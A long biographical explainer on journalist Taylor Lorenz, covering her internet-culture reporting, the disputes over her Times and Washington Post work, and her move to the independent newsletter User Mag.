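# Taylor Lorenz: an internet-culture reporter's career from The Atlantic to User Mag

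## Who is Taylor Lorenz, and how did internet culture become her beat?

Taylor Lorenz is an American journalist who covers technology by reporting on the people who use it: influencers, teenagers on Instagram, YouTubers and their fans, and the companies and campaigns that want to reach them. She has worked at The Atlantic, The New York Times and The Washington Post. Her book *Extremely Online* (2023) was a national bestseller, according to the Woodhull Foundation's short biography, *Taylor Lorenz*. Since 2024 she has worked independently, with the newsletter User Mag and the podcast Power User.

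Lorenz reports on internet culture, meaning the habits, jokes, communities and celebrities that form online. Conventional technology reporters follow companies' earnings, products and boardrooms. Lorenz told the public radio programme On the Media in 2021 that she covered "tech from the user side", and in October 2024 she told Parker Molloy, who writes the newsletter The Present Age, that she was less interested in shake-ups on Facebook's board than in what technology does to culture, business and politics. For a platform like YouTube, that means asking who makes the videos, who pays the creators and what their fans do next. This approach rests on an argument she later made in her book, which The New Republic summarised as the claim that almost every social platform owes its success to its users.

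By Lorenz's account, many editors in the 2010s did not see it that way. She told On the Media that reporters who pitched such stories often heard that this was "not a story for us", or that it was too messy. She attributed this to editors who did not grasp how much power online celebrities had and, more pointedly, to male journalists and editors who did not care (she exempted the Times, her employer at the time). She told Molloy that critics called her a YouTube journalist and asked why she wasted her time on a site for cat videos. On the podcast Creator Science, she recalled hearing for about five years that she was a blogger and not a real journalist.

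Nearly all of this is her own testimony, and she has a stake in it, but it is easy to believe. Her own history of the period describes the YouTube of 2011 as a hub for low-quality cat videos, so the sneer had some basis. By 2020 attitudes had changed enough that Fortune's *Taylor Lorenz*, a profile in its list of notable people under 40, described technology reporting as a job that had become "more sociological" and Lorenz as an authority in it.

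Jenna Wortham, Katie Notopoulos and Rae Votta were writing about online life and YouTubers before Lorenz, and she gives them credit. But Kat Tenbarge, then a reporter at Insider, told On the Media that the influencer beat would not exist without Lorenz.

### Creators and influencers

The words "creator" and "influencer" come up constantly on this beat, and Lorenz has argued publicly about their origins. A creator makes posts, videos or podcasts for an online audience, often for a living. An influencer is a creator whose following is worth something to advertisers or political campaigns. While at The Atlantic, Lorenz gave Columbia Journalism Review a similar definition of influencers as celebrities "native to social platforms" who can drive purchases and change behaviour.

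On 29 May 2019 WIRED published an article arguing that men were called creators and women influencers. Lorenz responded two days later in The Atlantic. *The Real Difference Between Creators and Influencers* (2019) starts in 2011, when YouTube wanted better programming and richer advertisers and began courting users with tens or hundreds of thousands of subscribers. People loosely called these users "YouTube stars", but the term did not quite fit, so YouTube adopted and promoted the word "creator". Other platforms had their own names, such as Viners on Vine and Pinfluencers on Pinterest, and "influencer" spread later. A passage reproduced in One Man & His Blog's *How did creators become influencers?* (2019) says that people ranked influencers below YouTubers because influencers arrived after YouTube had already certified its creators' worth. Lorenz (2019) was blunter in her newsletter, where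 she called the WIRED article "a bad take" and said that many young people who work across several platforms call themselves influencers whatever their gender.

One of the people WIRED interviewed replied in *Influencers vs. Creators, Journalists vs. Academics, USA vs. The World* (2019), a blog post about the gendered construction of expertise in the industry. The two explanations are compatible. Lorenz's history is good evidence about where "creator" came from, but a word can start in a company's marketing and still be applied more readily to men ten years later. To settle whether this happened, someone would have to count who uses which label for whom.

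The wider term, "creator economy", covers the creators, platforms, agencies and sponsors that make money from online audiences. Lorenz told Dazed (2023) that the phrase surfaced only during the pandemic. She had already been covering the business for years.

### From Tumblr to The Hill

Lorenz says she became a public internet personality in 2009, when she began posting on the blogging platform Tumblr and found an audience. She told On the Media that she also used to "flip" Instagram accounts, selling them through the messaging app Kik, and that she ran social media for Verizon before she worked in the press. Newsrooms first hired her for the skill she had already developed at building audiences online.

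The Daily Mail hired her as a social media editor in 2011, and by July 2014 she was its head of social media. She says she managed about a dozen people around the world, assigned and edited stories, and ran the social media accounts. She also says the Mail was the first media organisation to sign terms with Snapchat Discover, the app's section for publishers. In 2014 she also wrote briefly for The Daily Dot, a site about life online.

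Accounts of her next few years differ. Short biographies tend to put her at Business Insider from 2014 to 2017 and then at The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, in 2017. *Lorenz joining Daily Beast as tech reporter* (Roush, 2017), a trade-press report, lists several jobs between the two. It says she covered early-stage startups and tech culture for Business Insider, then left to consult for clients including Refinery29, WordPress and Maxim. For nearly two years she was also freelance director of strategy and partnerships at Mental Floss. She then joined two magazines, People and Entertainment Weekly, as an executive producer and started INSTANT, their video brand about internet celebrities, before moving to The Hill. Roush did not date the separate jobs, but together they leave no time for three unbroken years at Business Insider. She may well have started there in 2014, but she had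 surely left well before 2017.

At The Hill, Lorenz was senior editor and director of emerging platforms, and she covered national politics, breaking news and protests. Roush also mentions her coverage of the 2016 presidential race on social media, apparently for The Hill, which would mean she started there in 2016 or earlier. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, reports that by August 2017 she had covered 120 protests in a year, which also suggests that start date.

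On 12 August 2017, as white nationalists and counter-protesters clashed in Charlottesville, Virginia, Lorenz was walking with an anti-fascist march and streaming it live to The Hill's Facebook page. A man drove a car into the crowd, killing Heather Heyer and injuring at least 19 other people, and Lorenz caught it on her phone. She kept filming as paramedics worked. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Journalist Taylor Lorenz punched while filming aftermath of fatal attack* (2017), another man repeatedly ordered her to stop, then punched her in the side of the face after she showed him her press pass. She fell and dropped her phone, cutting off the broadcast. Lorenz told Poynter that she followed him, shouting for the police, who arrested him. In November a court gave him a 270-day suspended sentence and a $209 fine for misdemeanour assault. Apart from some tweets, Lorenz did not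 report on the punch, which she thought far less important than the car attack.

### Young people as a news subject

The Daily Beast, a news and opinion site, hired her to cover technology in October 2017. She again wrote about online celebrities, as she had for INSTANT, along with social platforms and teenage trends. She profiled a six-year-old with 670,000 Instagram followers, a story that The Jordan Harbinger Show's *How Child Influencers Become Predator Magnets* lists among her work. She also wrote about DramaAlert, a YouTube gossip channel that she compared to the celebrity site TMZ. She stayed about half a year. *Lorenz hired by The Atlantic to cover tech* (Roush, 2018) announced on 30 April 2018 that she would join The Atlantic's technology team the following month.

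She had already written for The Atlantic that January, about the parents of teenage internet celebrities. The piece, which one blog reprinted under the heading *Raising a social-media star* (2018), opens with Jonas Bridges, a 14-year-old in Atlanta, telling his father that he has 1,000 fans. A few days later he has 3,000, then 5,000, with the prospect of money at 10,000, and his father asks his wife what the boy is talking about. Lorenz reported the subject from the parents' side. A child actor's parents know what is happening because they drive to auditions and sign contracts. InsideHook summarized her findings by saying that a child can become a star on social media without the parents knowing much about it, and that they then have to manage fame and serious money with no precedent to follow.

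Early in 2019 she looked at the same problem from another angle, in a story about children who discover that their parents have already put their lives online. Lorenz said in WFAE's *'The Atlantic': 'When Kids Realize Their Whole Life Is Already Online'* (2019) that the friction tends to start in middle school, when children want their own profiles and some say over what appears about them. Many parents simply tried to shield their children, but she wanted them to learn how the platforms work and talk to their children about them.

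Her best-known story from this period is probably her 18 December 2018 article on fake sponsorships. Aspiring influencers, including a couple of 15-year-olds, told Lorenz that they posted advertisements nobody had paid for. One Man & His Blog's *Five influencers influencing…* (2018) highlighted Sydney Pugh, a lifestyle influencer in Los Angeles who bought her own coffee at a local café, photographed it and wrote a caption in the stilted language of a paid post. The motive was partly commercial, because brands want to see earlier promotional work before they sign anyone. PRNEWS's *How Should Brands Handle Influencers Posting Fake Sponsored Content?* quoted Lorenz's line that "the hardest deal to land is your first". Status also mattered. One young influencer told her that people pretend to have deals "to seem cool", a quote that Campaign Canada repeated. Pixel Envy's *Faked Influence and Sponsorship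 Deals* quoted her observation that selling things to your fans might have looked like selling out a decade earlier, but now counted as success.

Lorenz also interviewed the owner of a sunglasses company, who complained anonymously that he had no control over the quality of the posts that carried his brand. Faking ads seems to have worked for some influencers. Lorenz told the news channel Cheddar that a lot of those she spoke to later got real deals out of their unpaid ads. Interviews like these are good evidence that people fake ads and of why they do it, but they provide very little evidence of how common the practice is. The Daily Front Row, a fashion publication, nevertheless told its readers that it was "pretty much par for the course".

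Lorenz also wrote about subjects other than fame and money. In July 2018 she described "flop accounts", Instagram pages that several teenagers run together, which began as places to mock other people's failed posts. The New Statesman later noted that by the time she wrote about them, many had become forums that looked like news outlets, where teenagers argued about feminism, guns and LGBTQ issues. In the article's opening, which a blog reprinted as *Taylor Lorenz in The Atlantic on Insta flop accounts* (2019), she attributed this to trolls, who had overrun Twitter, Reddit and Facebook Groups, and to the adults there, most of whom did not take teenagers seriously. Her syndicated Atlantic articles at Nextgov, a government technology site, also cover stolen Instagram accounts, bans on far-right figures and Uber passengers who get migraines from air fresheners.

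The flop accounts led to her research at Harvard. The Nieman Foundation's *Knight Visiting Nieman Fellows* lists her in the 2019 group, with a project on how members of Generation Z create, consume and distribute news on Instagram, including an in-depth survey of news accounts native to the app. These visiting fellowships support short projects, so she did not take a year away from reporting. She told Digiday in *The Atlantic’s Taylor Lorenz* that Instagram appealed to teenagers partly because it let them express their identity fluidly, while Facebook tied each of them to one profile.

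### The case for a personal brand

In December 2018, Nieman Lab, the Nieman Foundation's site about the future of news, published Lorenz's forecast for the coming year, *Personal branding is more powerful than ever*. She predicted that more journalists would work on a personal brand, the public identity and following that belong to a reporter rather than an employer. She gave two reasons. First, media companies were unstable and the channels that had carried their work, especially Facebook, had stopped delivering readers, so a journalist who brought an audience along would be safer and worth more to an employer. Second, someone who distrusts The New York Times as an institution may still follow a particular reporter there.

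Ezra Klein, Bill Simmons and Nate Silver had already built media businesses on large personal followings. Lorenz argued in her essay that the next group would not need millions of followers or have to tweet all day. An indispensable newsletter would be enough, and a podcast or an Instagram account might be too. She described a personal audience as a hedge and a source of bargaining power, and did not tell journalists to quit.

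The Signal's *Brand new venture*, a student journalist's feature from Lorenz's years at the Post, returned to the forecast after a run of well-known writers had left big publications for Substack, a platform that lets writers sell newsletters directly to readers. Those departures fit the forecast and even went beyond it. But the feature also tells the story of Charlie Warzel, who left the Times in 2021 and drew 16,000 subscribers, of whom 1,400 paid. After seven months he went to The Atlantic, having decided that he was worth more to a publication as part of a group than alone. Lorenz was cautious at that point. She said that she made no money from her own newsletter and that Substack suited commentators better than reporters, who generally need a team and solid legal protection.

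In October 2024, just after going independent, Lorenz described her career differently. She told Molloy that she had started as an independent blogger and had "never aspired to work at any of these places ever". Bloggers of her generation couldn't earn a living from their sites, so they used their followings to get jobs in traditional media. She also hoped that writing for famous publications would force powerful institutions to take the internet seriously.

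Some of this is accurate. She was on Tumblr two years before the Mail hired her, and blogs then offered few ways to get paid. "Never aspired" is harder to accept, because on Creator Science she remembered how proud she was of her first Atlantic feature and said she could hardly believe she had got it. Her account also leaves out the years she spent on social media strategy, partnerships and video, which probably taught her as much as Tumblr did about how to make money from online audiences. She was speaking to Molloy in the week she relaunched her newsletter as User Mag, when it was useful to present herself as having always been independent.

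She said the plan mostly didn't work. In her view, the pandemic did what the big names could not, by pushing so much of life online in 2020 that nobody could ignore it. By then she was at The New York Times, which she had joined in September 2019 (Roush, 2021, *Lorenz to join NY Times biz news desk*).

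## What did she report at The New York Times and The Washington Post, and what was disputed?

Lorenz had been at The New York Times for less than two months when it published one of her best-known articles, "'OK Boomer' Marks the End of Friendly Generational Relations", on 29 October 2019. Teenagers on the video app TikTok were using the phrase to dismiss older people who lectured them. In CBS News' *OK, boomer*, Lorenz explained that "boomer" had become shorthand for the establishment. Young people facing student debt and climate change did not want lectures from the generation whose policies they blamed for these problems. She had also found hundreds of "OK, boomer" phone cases, shirts and bedsheets on sale.

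Within days, a 25-year-old member of New Zealand's parliament had used "OK, boomer" on an older colleague who interrupted her speech on climate change. Noguchi (2019) reported for NPR that a trademark lawyer had found five applications to register the phrase, then a sixth from Fox Entertainment, which wanted it for a television show. In January 2020, 12 days before his 65th birthday, Chief Justice John Roberts used it in a hypothetical question during an age-discrimination case, according to the Associated Press' *'OK, Boomer' makes a Supreme Court appearance in age case* (2020).

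The phrase had been spreading since early 2019, so Lorenz did not start the fad, though she probably introduced it to many people over 30. A student writing for Los Angeles Times HS Insider called her headline an overstatement because teenagers meant the phrase as a light-hearted rebuff. That criticism seems right, since a joke's popularity is poor evidence of how the generations get along.

### Paid memes and an uncredited dance

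On the evening of 12 February 2020, some of the largest meme accounts on Instagram posted what looked like private messages from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. In one, he asks for a meme to show everyone he is "the cool candidate". The account's owner replies that this will cost about a billion dollars, and Bloomberg asks where to send the money. Some users could not tell whether the posts were advertisements or a joke the accounts had planned together, according to Axios' *Mike Bloomberg embraces the meme* (2020).

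Lorenz reported that Michael Bloomberg's campaign was paying for posts on Instagram meme accounts and working with Meme 2020, a new company created by Mick Purzycki, who ran the meme business Jerry Media. BuzzFeed News' *Huge Instagram Meme Accounts Are Shilling For Michael Bloomberg* credited the Times with first reporting the accounts involved and listed 18 of them, one run by a BuzzFeed employee. A campaign aide told Lorenz that tweeting from the candidate's own account was "a very 2008 strategy". In a radio interview, Tri States Public Radio's *Meme 2020 Creates Bloomberg Sponsored Internet Content* (2020), she estimated the cost at more than a million dollars, based on what such accounts usually charge. The campaign would not give a figure.

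Facebook's disclosure rules did not cover the posts. Facebook, which owns Instagram, made political advertisers prove their identity and disclose their spending only for advertisements they bought from Facebook, and Bloomberg's campaign had paid the account owners directly. Two days after the memes appeared, Facebook changed its policy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook reverses its policy on paid influencers after Bloomberg memes* (2020). Campaigns that Facebook had authorised to run political advertising could now pay influencers if the posts carried a "paid partnership" label. They still did not have to reveal what they paid, and the posts would not appear in Facebook's public library of political advertisements. Facebook said it acted after hearing from several campaigns, so Lorenz's article was at most one of several causes. She reported on hidden political payments again after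 she left newspapers.

That same week she published a story about Jalaiah Harmon, a 14-year-old from the Atlanta suburbs. Longreads (2020) quoted its account of how Harmon came home from school on 25 September 2019, choreographed a difficult routine to the song "Lottery" and posted it to Instagram, where it got about 13,000 views. In October another user brought the dance to TikTok and changed some of the moves at the end. Charli D'Amelio, one of the app's biggest stars, and many others then performed it. The dance became famous as the Renegade, but none of these influencers named Harmon. Longreads saw a wider pattern of Black teenagers shaping popular culture without getting credit.

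Harmon then received credit quickly. KVIA's *Jalaiah Harmon, the teen who created the viral Renegade dance* (2020) reported that K Camp, the rapper whose song the dance was set to, thanked her in a video that Friday, and that she danced at the NBA All-Star Game in Chicago on Sunday. Scholastic told schoolchildren that the Times article "changed everything". But Uproxx pointed out that Rebecca Jennings had written about the ownership of viral dances for Vox earlier that month, and credited both Jennings and Lorenz with drawing attention to Harmon. Harmon had also spent months posting comments on TikTok to claim the dance, which is how the Times found her.

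### A libel suit and a misattributed slur

On 14 August 2020 the Times published Lorenz's investigation of Ariadna Jacob, whose company, Influences, managed young TikTok creators and ran houses where they lived and worked. Residents told Lorenz that promised income never arrived, that a kitchen had a security camera, and that the water and electricity went off in one house. Jacob sued Lorenz and the Times in federal court a year later.

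In *Jacob v. Lorenz*, Judge Edgardo Ramos had to assume at this stage that Jacob's factual allegations were true and decide whether they amounted to libel. He found that most did not, dismissed the suit in September 2022 and gave Jacob limited permission to try again. MediaPost's *Judge Dismisses Libel Suit Against 'New York Times' and Taylor Lorenz* reported his view that rewriting could not fix her complaints about statements that were true, harmless to her reputation or plainly opinion. Jacob's new complaint alleged that the utilities had never gone off, although her own side had told Lorenz before publication that it was "factually true" that they had.

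In June 2023 Ramos let one claim go forward, over a former client's statement to Lorenz that Jacob "leaked my nudes and sent them to business partners", among others. Jacob admitted telling a consultant about the pictures, but denied leaking them. While checking the story, Lorenz had assured Jacob's team in writing that nobody was alleging a public leak, only that Jacob had sent the pictures to people privately. The article still printed the client's quotation.

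To win, Jacob would have to show "actual malice", meaning that Lorenz and the Times knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Times argued that "leaked" can describe a private disclosure. Ramos refused to reconsider, in a decision excerpted in Reason's *Libel Lawsuit Against N.Y. Times and Taylor Lorenz*. He reasoned that "leaked" and "sent" described separate acts, and that Lorenz had treated leaking as something public in her own emails. He did not find that she had lied or that the quotation was false, but the emails are awkward for her because they show she had noticed the distinction before the article blurred it.

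In February 2021, Lorenz listened to a conversation on Clubhouse, a live audio app, about the Reddit users who had driven up the price of GameStop shares. She tweeted that the investor Marc Andreessen had used a slur for disabled people and that nobody in the room had objected. The speaker was actually Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner. Fox News reported that Lorenz made the accusation on a Saturday and issued a formal correction naming Horowitz the following Tuesday. Dreyfuss (2022), in *What the Harassment of Journalist Taylor Lorenz Can Teach Newsrooms*, wrote that she corrected the mistake within minutes. Both accounts could be true if she posted a quick correction first and a fuller statement later. Her critics continued to criticize her for days.

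### Tucker Carlson and the research on harassment

On 9 March 2021 Lorenz asked her Twitter followers to support women facing online harassment, and wrote that a year of harassment and smears had "destroyed my life". Tucker Carlson read this out that night on his Fox News show, which usually drew three to four million viewers, and said she seemed to have "one of the best lives in the country". The Times accused him of using "a calculated and cruel tactic" to unleash harassment on a chosen target. Fox replied that no journalist was immune from legitimate criticism. The next evening Carlson called Lorenz a "deeply unhappy narcissist", and a guest accused her of harassing children and teenagers.

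The Associated Press's *Carlson, Times tussle over online harassment of journalist* (2021) linked the episode to an older feud. Carlson had said on air in 2020 that the Times was preparing a story about his house in Maine, and he named the journalists supposedly working on it. They later reported online abuse and, in one case, an attempted break-in. The Times never ran such a story. Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who sometimes appeared on Carlson's show, sided with Carlson in the dispute over Lorenz. He argued that people who join polarising debates should expect pushback and that online insults were not persecution.

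The Associated Press quoted a message in which the sender told Lorenz 11 times to kill herself. Dreyfuss, a researcher at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, catalogued stalking, websites devoted to attacking her, and swatting (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home). People also pestered the sources named in her articles, sometimes demanding that they retract their interviews. Much of this catalogue comes from Lorenz's own account, supplemented by the centre's research on social media. Dreyfuss wanted newsrooms to treat harassment as a hazard of the beat and train reporters for it, and Lorenz wanted them to pay reporters for the hours it took up.

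Researchers at New York University and the International Women's Media Foundation tried to measure how harmful speech on Twitter changes after a famous critic singles someone out. They collected tweets that mentioned Lorenz before and after Carlson's segment, and again around an attack by Greenwald in August 2021. Software called Perspective scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for qualities such as toxicity, threats and insults, and the researchers tracked the average over a moving 24-hour window. They reported in Brookings' *Gender-based online violence spikes after prominent media attacks* that the rate of harmful speech rose by 115% after Carlson's segment and by 144% after Greenwald's attack. It rose by 65% for Virginia Heffernan, another journalist Carlson targeted.

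In an email exchange that The Post Millennial reproduced, Greenwald objected that this reasoning would put a journalist at the most powerful newspapers off-limits to criticism. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *This is the World in Which We Live*, doubted the categories and complained that the study had no controls, since anybody with a large audience probably brings abuse on the people they mention. His complaint limits what the study can show, but it does not refute the main finding. The researchers measured the rate of harmful language, so more attention alone would not produce their result. They cannot show that Carlson or Greenwald intended that result, or that a mild critic with the same reach would have had a smaller effect. Software of this kind can also give a bad score to a tweet that quotes an insult to condemn it. The foundation was also not neutral, because it had publicly defended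 Lorenz against Carlson.

### Naming the owner of Libs of TikTok

Lorenz joined The Washington Post as a columnist in March 2022 and left in October 2024, two months after a dispute over an image of President Biden. A few weeks after she joined, MSNBC ran a segment about the harassment study. She complained that the segment had brought her more abuse, and Mediaite's *Taylor Lorenz Blasts MSNBC After Segment On Online Harassment Leads to More* quoted her saying that few people in charge of newsrooms understood the modern internet. On 3 April she wrote on Twitter that doxxing, which usually means publishing someone's identity or private details online against their wishes, was "not ok in any situation".

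Sixteen days later the Post published her article on Libs of TikTok, an anonymous Twitter account with more than 648,000 followers. The account reposted videos, mostly by LGBTQ people, with captions designed to provoke outrage, and Fox News and other conservative outlets picked up the videos. In *Meet the woman behind Libs of TikTok*, Lorenz (2022) identified the owner as Chaya Raichik, who was selling real estate in Brooklyn when she created the account.

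The Libs of TikTok account had used several names since November 2020, including @ChayaRaichik. Under earlier names it had promoted claims of election fraud and posted from the crowd at the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Travis Brown, a software developer, had published this history on Twitter the weekend before the article appeared. Raichik had registered a web domain for Libs of TikTok under her full name, with a phone number that matched the one on her real estate listing. Lorenz called the number and visited an address to ask for comment.

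Raichik accused Lorenz of doxxing her, and Lorenz replied that Raichik's identity was already public. Skolnik (2022) reported in *On Twitter, "Libs of TikTok" stokes culture wars outrage* that conservatives also accused Lorenz of hypocrisy. In *Critics Erupt After WaPo Journalist Unveils Libs of TikTok Owner's Secret Identity*, published on the Christian site Faithwire, Hallowell (2022) reported that Raichik had gone into hiding. In the New Statesman article *Who has the right to be anonymous?*, Tamkin (2022) wrote that Lorenz had "confirmed" the name, choosing that word because of the domain registration.

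Lorenz was right that anyone could have found the name, but most people had not, and an article in the Post reached far more of them than a developer's Twitter thread could. Raichik therefore had a case under the usual definition, and Lorenz's own tweet had made no exceptions. A better defence is that the public had good reason to know. Raichik had boasted that teachers lost their jobs after appearing on the account. The press secretary to Florida's governor said the account had informed her views on a state law restricting classroom discussion of sexuality and gender identity. Raichik's earlier posts also helped readers judge her description of herself as merely bringing small stories to light.

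Lorenz went further, writing that the account was "directly impacting legislation". Her main evidence was the press secretary's remark and a count by Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group, of 138 public interactions between the press secretary and the account. This shows that an official liked the account and learned from it, but not that the law would have been any different without it.

The two women later met. In February 2024 Lorenz interviewed Raichik, by then a public figure under her own name, for another Post article.

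### Two more disputes at the Post

In May 2022 Lorenz reported that the Biden administration was "pausing" its new Disinformation Governance Board, part of the Department of Homeland Security. The board's director, Nina Jankowicz, had faced weeks of hostile coverage and online abuse, including threats of violence, and resigned soon afterwards. Lorenz argued that the administration had set Jankowicz up to fail. She recognized a pattern from her own experience, in which influencers and television hosts turn one employee into the face of an institution they dislike. Her account convincingly explains the attacks on Jankowicz, but it is less useful for judging whether the board was a good idea, since a reader could deplore the threats and still not want a government office with that name.

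In June 2022, The Post published her article about creators who had gained an audience and an income by covering the defamation trial between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard. The article originally stated that two YouTubers it mentioned had been asked for comment, but one objected that the request had come only after publication. The Post removed the statement without telling readers, then admitted that this had broken its corrections policy. In its correction, the paper said it had contacted only one of the two before publication. It also withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to one of Depp's lawyers.

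Lorenz blamed a miscommunication with an editor. She said she had not written the line about contacting the YouTubers and had not known it was in the article. If so, the original error was an editor's, and the silent deletion made it look much worse. None of the corrections affected her main point about the money to be made from the trial. But asking people for comment is basic to reporting, and the article was about creators who were telling their audiences not to trust the press.

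In December 2022 Twitter temporarily suspended her account. Elon Musk, who had bought the company that autumn and had just suspended several other journalists, wrote that the reason was "prior doxxing action". Lorenz said the suspension came after she had asked Musk for comment on a story. Both explanations could be true, but Musk's does not account for the timing, since Twitter could have suspended her for an old offence at any time after he bought it.

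### *Extremely Online*

Simon & Schuster published *Extremely Online* in October 2023. Lorenz tells the history of social media through its users instead of its founders, starting with mothers who blogged in the 2000s. In her account, companies repeatedly build a product for one purpose, users find a better one, and the companies are slow to notice or to pay the users. She also describes how early fame harmed women such as Julia Allison, a New York writer who received a great deal of misogynistic abuse.

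Vine's founders expected people to use the app's six-second videos to share moments from their lives. Young comedians and pranksters used it to perform instead, and the most popular of them drew millions of followers. In 2015 a group of these stars offered to keep making videos for Vine if it paid them about $1.2 million each. Vine refused, and many of them took their audiences to other platforms. In October 2016 Vine's owner, Twitter, announced that it would close the app.

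The story supports Lorenz's argument up to a point. Vine's users decided what the app was for, and it declined when they left. But Vine was also competing with Instagram, which had added video in 2013, so the walkout doesn't fully explain the decline. Twitter also still decided whether to pay the creators and whether to keep Vine open. The creators' real protection was that their fans would follow them elsewhere, an argument Lorenz had made to journalists in 2018.

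## Why did she leave The Washington Post, and how do User Mag and Power User work?

Lorenz acted on that argument on 1 October 2024, when she announced that she was leaving The Washington Post to run her own publication, User Mag, on Substack. Less than two months earlier, the Post had begun reviewing an image of President Biden that she had shared with friends. Accounts differ on whether the review had anything to do with her exit.

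| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February | Lorenz announces Power User, a video podcast with Vox Media, to start on 21 March |
| June | Mark Seibel, her editor at the Post, retires |
| Late June or early July | She decides to go independent, by her account, and resumes regular newsletter posts |
| 14 August | She shares the Biden image, and the Post starts looking into it |
| 19–22 August | She attends the Democratic National Convention with a content creator's credentials |
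| 1 October | She announces her exit and launches User Mag |
| 8 December | The news site Semafor reports that Vox is ending its Power User deal |

### The Biden image

On 14 August Lorenz went to a White House event for influencers and took a selfie with Biden behind her. She shared it on Instagram only with her "close friends" list, with the words "War criminal" and a frowning face below him. Jon Levine, a New York Post reporter who often criticised her, got hold of the image and posted it on X that day. Lorenz replied, "You people will fall for any dumbass edit someone makes." A fact-checking note then appeared on Levine's post, citing her as the source for the claim that the caption was fake.

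Lorenz's original post did include the caption. NPR's *‘Washington Post’ reviews star columnist Taylor Lorenz's 'war criminal' jab at Biden* (2024) reported that NPR had obtained a copy of the post and that four people with direct knowledge had confirmed it. About an hour after sharing the picture, she deleted it and reposted it without the caption. She told her editors that someone else had added the words. After NPR verified the post, she acknowledged to her editors that she had shared the image, according to NPR's *Taylor Lorenz leaves 'Washington Post' after rift with editors*.

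Her word "edit" may have been literally accurate. Someone on the close friends list told Mediaite that a third party had added the caption and Lorenz had shared the result (*Taylor Lorenz Supporters Decry ‘Harassment Campaign’ as Washington Post Probes Biden Meme*). But anyone reading her reply would conclude, as the fact-checkers did, that she had never posted the caption.

The same friend said the caption was a joke about the singer Lucy Dacus, who had responded with "war criminal" and a frowning face when Barack Obama put her on his summer playlist. That is believable, because the wording and the typed frown match. But pro-Palestinian protesters were using the same words about Biden seriously, and someone who didn't know the meme could not have told the difference. In October Lorenz told The New Yorker that every president in her lifetime was a war criminal, and NPR repeated the remark,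 which made the caption harder to defend as only a joke.

Jen Golbeck, a University of Maryland professor who studies online extremism, wrote to the Post's leaders that the outcry was a harassment campaign and that punishing Lorenz would be giving in to it. This worry was reasonable, given the abuse Lorenz had faced in earlier years. But her critics' motives don't affect whether she told her editors the truth. Three people at the Post told NPR that she had lost the trust of the newsroom's leaders by posting the image and then deliberately misleading them about it.

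### Did the image cause her exit?

Lorenz never wrote for the Post again after the review began, and the paper announced no findings. The Post said she had "resigned to pursue a career in independent journalism", according to the Associated Press' *Reporter Taylor Lorenz exits Washington Post after investigation into Instagram post* (2024). Lorenz told NPR that she had "no idea about their review" and was on good terms with the paper. In Business Insider's *Tech journalist Taylor Lorenz breaks down her Substack plans* (2024), she said that she had been planning to leave for months and that the image was unrelated.

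Some of the evidence for her version predates the image. Molloy noticed that Lorenz had been posting steadily to her newsletter since July, and Lorenz explained that she was trying a soft launch after deciding to quit. For months before the incident, her X profile had mentioned the newsletter and the podcast but not the Post. She told Business Insider that she had already doubted the job was for the long term, and that Seibel's departure was the tipping point.

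She also spent the summer preparing. *Afterlife*, a set of profiles by several writers in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that she consulted dozens of journalists about a business plan, considered taking outside investment and set up a company (Bose, 2024). She arranged her first sponsorship, promoting Bloomberg's Screentime conference, well before the launch. The convention is weaker evidence because it took place the week after the image surfaced, though she had probably arranged her credentials earlier.

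The image may therefore help explain when she left, but it can't explain why she wanted to go. She had mused to associates about leaving after the November elections, and she told Business Insider that she first thought of waiting until January. She moved sooner for commercial reasons. People cut back on subscriptions around New Year, advisers warned her against launching just before the holidays, and she had several offers in October that she did not want to refuse. These reasons are sensible, but the dispute gave her another, since she understandably wouldn't want to spend the autumn at a paper whose editors no longer trusted her. She would probably have left within months anyway, though the unpublished review could change that judgement if it showed that she had no future at the Post.

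### Her case against legacy media

"Legacy media" is Lorenz's usual term for established newspapers, magazines and broadcasters. She complains mainly that their senior editors do not understand the internet. She told Hickey (2024), in *Taylor Lorenz on User Magazine*, that big stories of hers had sat unpublished because an editor with 30 years in print did not see why they mattered. She did not name the stories, so readers cannot judge whether the editors had good reasons to hold them.

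She also disliked having to turn everything into an article of 800 to 1,400 words. Her best-known work from Charlottesville was a livestream, but once she became a full-time reporter she had to make videos and podcasts on the side. And she no longer wanted to write neutrally about legislation she opposed, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which she regards as censorship. In her launch announcement, which the technology writer Molly White excerpted at length, she declared the "view from nowhere" style of journalism over and promised to be open about her opinions.

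The freedom to answer critics seems to have mattered at least as much. Lorenz told Business Insider that when Tucker Carlson and others attacked her, the most stressful part was "managing my employer", because she was "basically never allowed to respond". Bose reports that Lorenz argued an employer's silence lets bad-faith stories take hold. On her own, she said, she could make reaction videos and earn money from the attacks.

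"Never" is too strong, because in 2022 she blamed an editor in repeated tweets for mistakes in one of her articles, and the Post's media columnist wrote that the paper had given her permission to do so. As a columnist, she also had more leeway than a reporter. But the same year, the Post fired one reporter over that reporter's own tweets and suspended another for sharing a joke, so Lorenz had good reason to think her leeway had limits.

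She was also pessimistic about the industry. Before deciding, she asked former colleagues at the Times to introduce her to the oldest journalists they knew. They told her they wished they had taken more risks, and even those in senior jobs expected to be laid off eventually. She didn't think a famous employer still helped reporters get access, and told Hickey that she got far more of it at the Democratic convention as a creator than her Post colleagues got as journalists.

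Lorenz acknowledged that she lost some protection by leaving The Washington Post. The paper had protected her against physical threats, and she told Business Insider that its security had been "so amazing". She would now rely on friends who were lawyers for legal help, and she planned to take her most contentious stories to outlets that could defend them.

### How User Mag works

User Mag covers how people use technology, as Lorenz did for years as an employee. According to its site, it publishes one to three issues a week, mostly articles of 600 to 1,200 words, along with interviews, videos and longer investigations. Anyone can subscribe for free. Subscribers who pay $9 a month can also comment, join subscriber-only chats and read exclusive analysis. Readers who object to Substack can email Lorenz and pay her directly.

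Lorenz writes User Mag herself and says it has no investors or corporate backing. At the launch, she told Business Insider that Zoe Jensen, who had been helping her, would become a contributor. But the site describes a network of paid contributors as something Lorenz would build if she had the money. She wanted subscriptions to cover everything because she thought relying on advertising made some work much harder. If enough people paid, she could keep her podcast and YouTube videos free.

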